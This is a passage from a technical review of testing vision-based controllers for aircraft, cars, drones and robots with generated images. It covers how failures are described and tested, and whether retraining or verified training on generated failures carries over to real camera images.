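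A second classifier made this mistake on 25% of the generated images and a third on only 1%, which suggests that the images did show minivans. But the third classifier labelled 6 of 16 matching real photographs as snowploughs. The description therefore helped find errors on real photographs, though the error rate on generated images poorly predicted the rate on photographs.

People find it hard to describe groups of failures too. Johnson and colleagues showed 15 people 40 groups of images containing objects that a detector had missed. The participants wrote 180 descriptions, which the researchers tested on new photographs. Descriptions of groups found by clustering programs were right more often than descriptions of randomly chosen errors. But the researchers found no significant link between how many images in a group matched a description and whether the detector did worse on such images.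 Participants also often described the same group differently.

A description can be true of every failure without naming the cause. *What could go wrong?* (2024) raises a similar objection to using a language model to judge how two sets of images differ, because the model can confirm the difference but not whether it is related to the failure.

### Naming the failures of robots

Newer methods apply vision-language models to whole runs. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, automated the inspection that Chakraborty and Bansal had done by hand. Their program keeps a frame from around the failure only if it differs clearly from the last one kept. Gemini 2.5 Pro explains what went wrong, and another model, o4-mini, sorts the explanations into named groups. It repeats the sorting several times with differently worded instructions,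 then merges the results.

The explanations agreed with those of experts 76% of the time on 100 simulated videos of kitchen robots and 57% of the time on 30 real videos. The groups covered all eight of the experts' failure types. However, o4-mini both created the groups and judged how well they matched, so this result is weaker evidence than a comparison by humans would be.

The program linked an indoor robot's collisions to protruding corners, glass doors and featureless walls, all of which Chakraborty and Bansal had identified by hand. The researchers then collected extra training data in the places the groups indicated. Training on this data reduced the robot's failure rate from 46% of runs to 18%, while the same amount of data from evenly spread places reduced it only to 34%. The groups were evidently useful, even if some explanations were wrong. Gupta and colleagues warn that such models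 can produce plausible but incorrect explanations.

Classifying failures by type now costs little. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini, at about one cent per failed run, to assign one of ten failure types, such as a failed grasp or no progress. They then trained a small network to predict the type from the controller's internal features. Compared with always guessing the most common type, the network's accuracy in simulation was up to 149% higher on familiar tasks and up to 79% higher on new ones.

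These gains are small in absolute terms. The measure counts every type equally, so always guessing the same type scores about 10% if all ten types occur, and the best results would then be about 25% and 18%. The controller's features contain some information about the kind of failure, but probably too little to replace looking at the images. A fixed list of ten types also can't reveal a new type, and "failed grasp" describes what happened but not which lighting or object caused it.

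### Testing a description

Wherever a description comes from, it should pass the same test. New images that fit it must cause failures more often than matched controls, which differ only in the condition described:

effect = failure rate with the condition − failure rate of the matched controls

To test the description "low sun across the centreline", each pair of runs should share the same starting state and, where the generator allows it, the same latent code. Otherwise the prompt may also change the shadows, the road markings or the apparent position of the aircraft. The tester should draw the codes at random, because an optimiser could find failures in almost any condition. The images need the same blind checks used in the taxiing protocol.

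A description can't be tested on the failures that suggested it. The more descriptions a tester tries, the more are likely to pass by chance. If 40 useless descriptions are tested at a 5% significance threshold, about two will pass. A description that passes may still contain unnecessary words, so the tester should remove words one at a time, as Wiles and colleagues did with their captions, and check whether the effect remains.

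The same comparison then has to hold on real images taken from about the same positions with and without low sun. A tester needs about 60 independent real runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 30%. A few dozen photographs can confirm only a very strong effect.

Some conditions are hard to put into words. Julian and colleagues' aircraft left the runway when it crossed the centreline in a gap between two dashes, but safe and failing runs would probably both get the caption "a runway with a dashed centreline". The tester can describe this condition better with a number, by recording the distance from each crossing point to the nearest dash, and can then compare crossings in the gaps with crossings on the paint.

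## Whether retraining on generated failures makes controllers safer

If a tester finds that low sun across the centreline makes the controller steer the aircraft off the runway, the usual remedy is to train the controller on more images with low sun. Generated failures are convenient for this because the search can produce any number of them, each labelled with the state it should show. But if the same generator supplies both the training images and the next test, the controller can improve on that test without getting any better on a real runway.

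### The retraining loop

1. Search for failing runs and discard those with invalid images.
2. Find the correct action for each remaining image.
3. Mix the new images with the old training data.
4. Train the controller further on the mixture.
5. Search again with the same budget, and repeat.

The second step, finding the correct output for each image, is easy for the taxiing aircraft because the network estimates position and heading, which the tester already gave the generator. If a controller steers directly from the image, the tester can calculate the correct angle from the steering law. Driving in traffic has no such formula, so the tester needs a human expert or a planning program that is given the position of every object. The useful images often come from early in the run, because half a second before a crash there may be no action that prevents it.

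The fifth step is necessary because a retrained controller steers the aircraft to new positions, where it may fail on images that the old controller never received.

Chakraborty and colleagues retrained the taxiing controller in this way, using X-Plane's images instead of generated ones. They had to repeat the failure images in the training data to give them enough influence. The set of failing starts shrank by about a fifth. Retraining can't eliminate all of these failures, because an aircraft that starts too close to the edge has no room to turn back.

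Another experiment kept the controller unchanged and added a second network trained to recognise images that lead to failure. Each time this network flagged an image, the aircraft slowed by 0.01 m/s. The share of analysed conditions that led to failure fell from 25.75% to 14.83%. The controller still makes the same errors on the same images, so the improvement comes from the aircraft slowing down or stopping.

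### How retraining can make things worse

Suppose the generator draws every wet runway from 4 m too far to one side. A picture labelled 0 m shows the view from 4 m, so training on such pictures teaches the network to subtract 4 m from its position estimate whenever the asphalt looks wet. The retrained network performs perfectly in the next search because those pictures have the same shift. On a real wet runway, it holds the aircraft 4 m off the centreline, even if the original network would have kept it in the middle. Measuring the position that each picture actually shows would catch this error before training.

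Retraining can fail even when the labels are correct. If the generated low-sun pictures all carry a faint texture that no camera produces, the network can learn to correct its estimate only when that texture is present. It then stops failing on generated images but still fails on real ones.

A controller can also overfit to the kind of situation a test uses. For example, training DiffusionDrive on Challenger-style traffic improved its results on Challenger's own test but not in closed loop.

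Retraining can also worsen performance on ordinary images. Suppose a controller fails in 0.1% of ordinary runs and 5% of low-sun runs, and low sun occurs in 1% of runs. Its overall failure rate is 0.149%. If retraining cuts the low-sun rate to 1% but raises the ordinary rate to 0.15%, the overall rate rises to 0.159%. Keeping old data in the training set reduces this risk, but the tester still has to measure ordinary performance afterwards.

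### Street scenes and Martian terrain

Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, tested whether the benefits of such training carry over to real photographs. Their method, DESIGNATE, retrains segmentation networks, which label pixels but do not steer.

For street scenes, the search chooses a car's position and heading in the AirSim simulator rather than a latent code. AirSim produces a map showing which pixels belong to cars, roads or buildings, and a GAN trained on photographs of European cities turns the map into a realistic picture. The same map gives the correct labels for that picture. An evolutionary algorithm looks for scenes that the network labels badly and that differ from those already found.

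The score for cars, which runs from 0 to 1, is the area where the predicted and true car pixels overlap, divided by the area that either covers. DESIGNATE also uses this score to detect lost labels. The network usually scores higher on the GAN's picture than on the simulator's, so DESIGNATE treats a score more than 0.1 lower as a sign that the GAN has drawn the scene wrongly, and discards the picture.

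This filter uses the network under test to check its own failures. It discards any real weakness that appears only in realistic pictures, and it can keep a picture with a missing car if the network also missed that car in the simulator's version. The network scored zero on a quarter of the street pictures that the search kept, so it must have scored 0.1 or less on the simulator's versions too. In a related experiment, Attaoui and colleagues noticed that the GAN made distant cars disappear, so some of these zeros may come from pictures that no longer show the labelled cars.

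They added as many as 900 pictures to a set of 2,975 street photographs, or to 16,064 Mars photographs for a second network that recognises sand, soil and rock. They trained each network for another 100 passes through the data, repeated the whole process ten times, and tested the networks on 500 real street photographs and 966 real Mars photographs. The Mars scores are the average overlap across all terrain types.

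| Added training data | Streets, median | Streets, lower quartile | Mars, median | Mars, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| None, but longer training | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Random GAN pictures | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Searched simulator pictures, no GAN | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| DESIGNATE | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

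Longer training alone accounts for 0.02 of the 0.08 gain on streets and 0.03 of the 0.09 gain on Mars. Retraining on DESIGNATE's images also beat retraining on random GAN images, by 0.05 on streets and 0.04 on Mars, so the search contributed much of the improvement. The worst street photographs improved most. At least 5% of street photographs scored zero with every other network in the table, whereas retraining with DESIGNATE raised the fifth percentile to 0.34.

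The upper quartile on Mars fell from 0.77 to 0.69, so the retrained network did worse on the kind of photograph it had handled best. Longer training without new pictures lowered it more, to 0.63, which suggests that the generated pictures did not cause the drop.

The study also included TACTIC, which does search latent codes. TACTIC uses a GAN to change the weather in real photographs, and searches the GAN's code for versions that the network labels badly. Training on these pictures gave a median of 0.84 on streets, no better than longer training alone, even though TACTIC had the advantage that its pictures were altered versions of 220 of the 500 test photographs.

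Incorrect labels may explain part of this. TACTIC's rain and daytime snow pictures were labelled as containing cars, but no cars were visible in them. However, the overall scores for TACTIC's pictures are too high to include those two groups, so it is unclear whether the two groups were used in training.

DESIGNATE's result is good evidence that generated images found by search can improve a network's performance on real photographs. But its GAN learned from the same street photographs as the network, and the test photographs came from the same collection. The gain therefore shows that new arrangements of familiar things help, but not that the network would perform better in fog. Outlining cars more accurately also does not necessarily prevent crashes.

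### Training against every latent code at once

Ma and colleagues do train controllers. Instead of collecting individual failures, they train on a bound that covers every latent code the generator accepts. They start from a controller that already works, then minimise

loss = λ₁ × performance loss + λ₂ × safety loss

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The performance loss keeps the controller good at its ordinary task. In an earlier version of the paper, it measured how far the new controller's actions strayed from the original's.

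For the safety loss, the verifier α,β-CROWN computes a lower and an upper bound on a safety score, such as the vehicle's distance to the left or right of the centreline, over K steps. The latent code may change at every step. Then

safety loss = (|lower bound| + |upper bound|) / (K − 1)

If the bounds on the aircraft's position over five steps are −2 m and +6 m, the safety loss is 8/4 = 2. The bounds have gradients, so training can adjust the controller's weights to pull both bounds towards the centreline.

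The bound covers every harmful latent code, including any that a search would miss. Because the verifier is conservative, the bound can also include positions that no code would cause. Training can therefore reduce the loss by making the controller safer or merely by making its network easier to verify.

The method concentrates on difficult starting states. During a warm-up period, it moves the worst starts from each training batch into a queue. Later batches mix random starts with starts from the queue, and it picks a queued start with a weight of

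e^(α × difficulty)

where α sets how strongly the method favours difficult starts. The difficulty is the safety loss plus the distance by which each bound exceeds the safety limit. With α = 1, a start with a difficulty of 3 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one with a difficulty of 1. If training makes a queued start safer, a harder one can take its place.

Training also begins with a short horizon and lengthens it in stages, because errors in the bounds grow with every step. This idea comes from *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024). At each stage, their method verifies one more step and puts the regions it can't verify back into the training data. It also keeps training on the earlier steps, so that extending the horizon doesn't make them less safe.

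Ma and colleagues tested their method on four systems. All the main generators were GANs with a code of ten numbers.

| System | Images for the generator | Picture size | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing aircraft in X-Plane | 20,000 | 8 × 16 | within 12.5 m of the centreline |
| Car in CARLA | 20,000 | 8 × 16 | within 1 m of the lane centre |
| One-tenth-scale car in a miniature city | CARLA generator plus 400 photographs | 8 × 16 | within 1 m of the lane centre |
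| Drone facing an obstacle in AirSim | 20,000 | 64 × 64 | height of 0.2 to 15 m, roll and pitch up to 69° |

The new controllers followed the path about as well as controllers from three other safe-training methods on the aircraft and cars, and did much better on the drone. One of the three methods, by Wu and colleagues, could not be used to train a drone controller because it involves trying to verify the controller on every possible 64 × 64 picture.

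The new controllers also had higher safety bounds than all three alternatives. Ma and colleagues report these bounds only in graphs, plotted against the horizon. Their formula limits any bound from 2,000 starts to 97%, even if every start is proved safe. In that case, an exact binomial calculation would support a bound of 99.85% at the same confidence.

The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the bound used to measure success is closely related to the one used in training. Another controller could be just as safe but score lower because its network is harder to verify.

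### What the guarantee takes from the generator

The guarantee concerns the share of starting states that are safe, and it holds only up to K steps. The drone's stated requirements cover height and tilt but not collision with the obstacle.

The guarantee also depends on the covering assumption. The verifier has to allow for the distance ε between real and generated images, but the conference paper gives no value for ε in its experiments. If the verifier ran without this margin, the bounds apply only to generated images.

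The training images left gaps even in the states that the generators learned to draw. The aircraft's training images came from within 10 m of the centreline, but the safety limit is 12.5 m. In CARLA, the images came from within 0.8 m of the lane centre, and the limit is 1 m. A vehicle close to failing could therefore be in a position for which the generator had no training images.

The guarantee can't show whether a controller has overfitted to the generator, because training and verification use the same one. Runs with real camera images could reveal this. Ma and colleagues report simulating 200-step runs from 100 random starts for each system, but they don't say whether the images came from the original camera or the generator. For the small physical car, the results are evidence about performance with a real camera only if the images came from that camera.

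They also compared the GAN with a diffusion generator on the taxiing aircraft. An extra network expands a short code into a noise image, and the diffusion model estimates the noise and subtracts it once:

image = expanded code − estimated noise

The controller trained with the GAN earned higher rewards and had better safety bounds. But this result is only weak evidence about ordinary diffusion models, which remove noise over many steps. A generator with less variety is also easier to verify against, so if each controller was verified on its own generator, the GAN-trained controller's better bounds could partly reflect a narrower range of images.

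### Three ways to use a found failure

Besides training on the generated image, the tester can use the failure to reweight existing data or to decide what real data to collect.

| Use of the failure | What the controller trains on | Harm from a false failure | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the generated image | new pictures with computed labels | can teach a wrong response | the pictures may carry generator traces |
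| Reweight existing data | recordings the team already has | wastes good recordings | adds no new situations |
| Collect real data | new recordings in the suspected condition | wastes collection time | somebody must find or stage the condition |

Seo and colleagues raised π0.5's success rate by reweighting its demonstrations, giving less weight to those that StressDream could turn into failures. The controller never trains on generated video, so it can't learn the video model's flaws. But reweighting only works if some demonstrations show a safer way to do the task. If the robot drops the bag from a height in every demonstration, lowering all the weights equally changes nothing.

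Majumdar and colleagues used real data instead, and their robot improved in the conditions that RoboART had predicted to be worst. Even a crude generated image can be useful for this, because it only has to show which condition to collect data in. Gupta and colleagues' experiment with an indoor robot is a better test of whether targeting helps, because it compared equal amounts of targeted and evenly spread data and found that the targeted data worked better.

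No study has yet compared all three uses on the same controller. For the taxiing aircraft, collecting real images of low sun is probably the best choice, because a pilot can taxi safely while the camera records. Generated images are more useful for two cars about to collide at speed, because nobody can safely record that. Reweighting takes the least work to try if the team already has varied recordings.

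### Telling real gains from fitted ones

To measure what retraining on failures contributes, a tester should compare four copies of the same controller. One stays as it is, one trains for longer on the old data, one trains on random generated images, and one trains on the failures that the search found. The last two should receive the same number of new images, and all three retrained copies should train for the same number of steps. DESIGNATE's experiment had all these controls, so its gain is easier to interpret than most.

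The tester then needs several kinds of test:

- a fresh search on the original generator
- random codes on that generator, in case retraining has only made failures harder for the optimiser to find
- a second generator with a different design and different training images
- real images of the condition that caused the failures
- real images of ordinary conditions
- real images of conditions that the tester kept out of both the search and the retraining

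If retraining reduces failures only on images from the original generator, the controller has probably fitted that generator. If failures decrease on images from both generators but not on real images, the controller may have learned something the two generators share. If the controller improves on real images with low sun but shows no change on wet nights, the gain is real but narrow.

Chakraborty and colleagues show how to reserve conditions for testing. They trained their failure detector on three runways in the morning and at night, then tested it in the evening on those runways and two new ones. With the standard alarm threshold, it caught over 99% of failing images on the new San Francisco runway but classified only 82 to 85% of all images there correctly, so it raised many false alarms. It also failed to predict some failures caused by yellow lines, which none of the training runways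 had. A test on more images from the three original runways would have revealed neither problem.

The final comparison between the original and retrained controllers has to be in closed loop. Measuring position errors on real images takes less work, but a controller can reduce its average error and still make a lasting error that takes the aircraft off the runway. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 20% to 10%, each controller needs about 200 runs, and for a fall from 2% to 1%, each needs about 2,300.

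These runs also lose some of their value each time an engineer uses the results to decide what to retrain next. After five rounds, the controller may be partly fitted to the real test conditions as well, so the tester should reserve at least one set of conditions for the last round.
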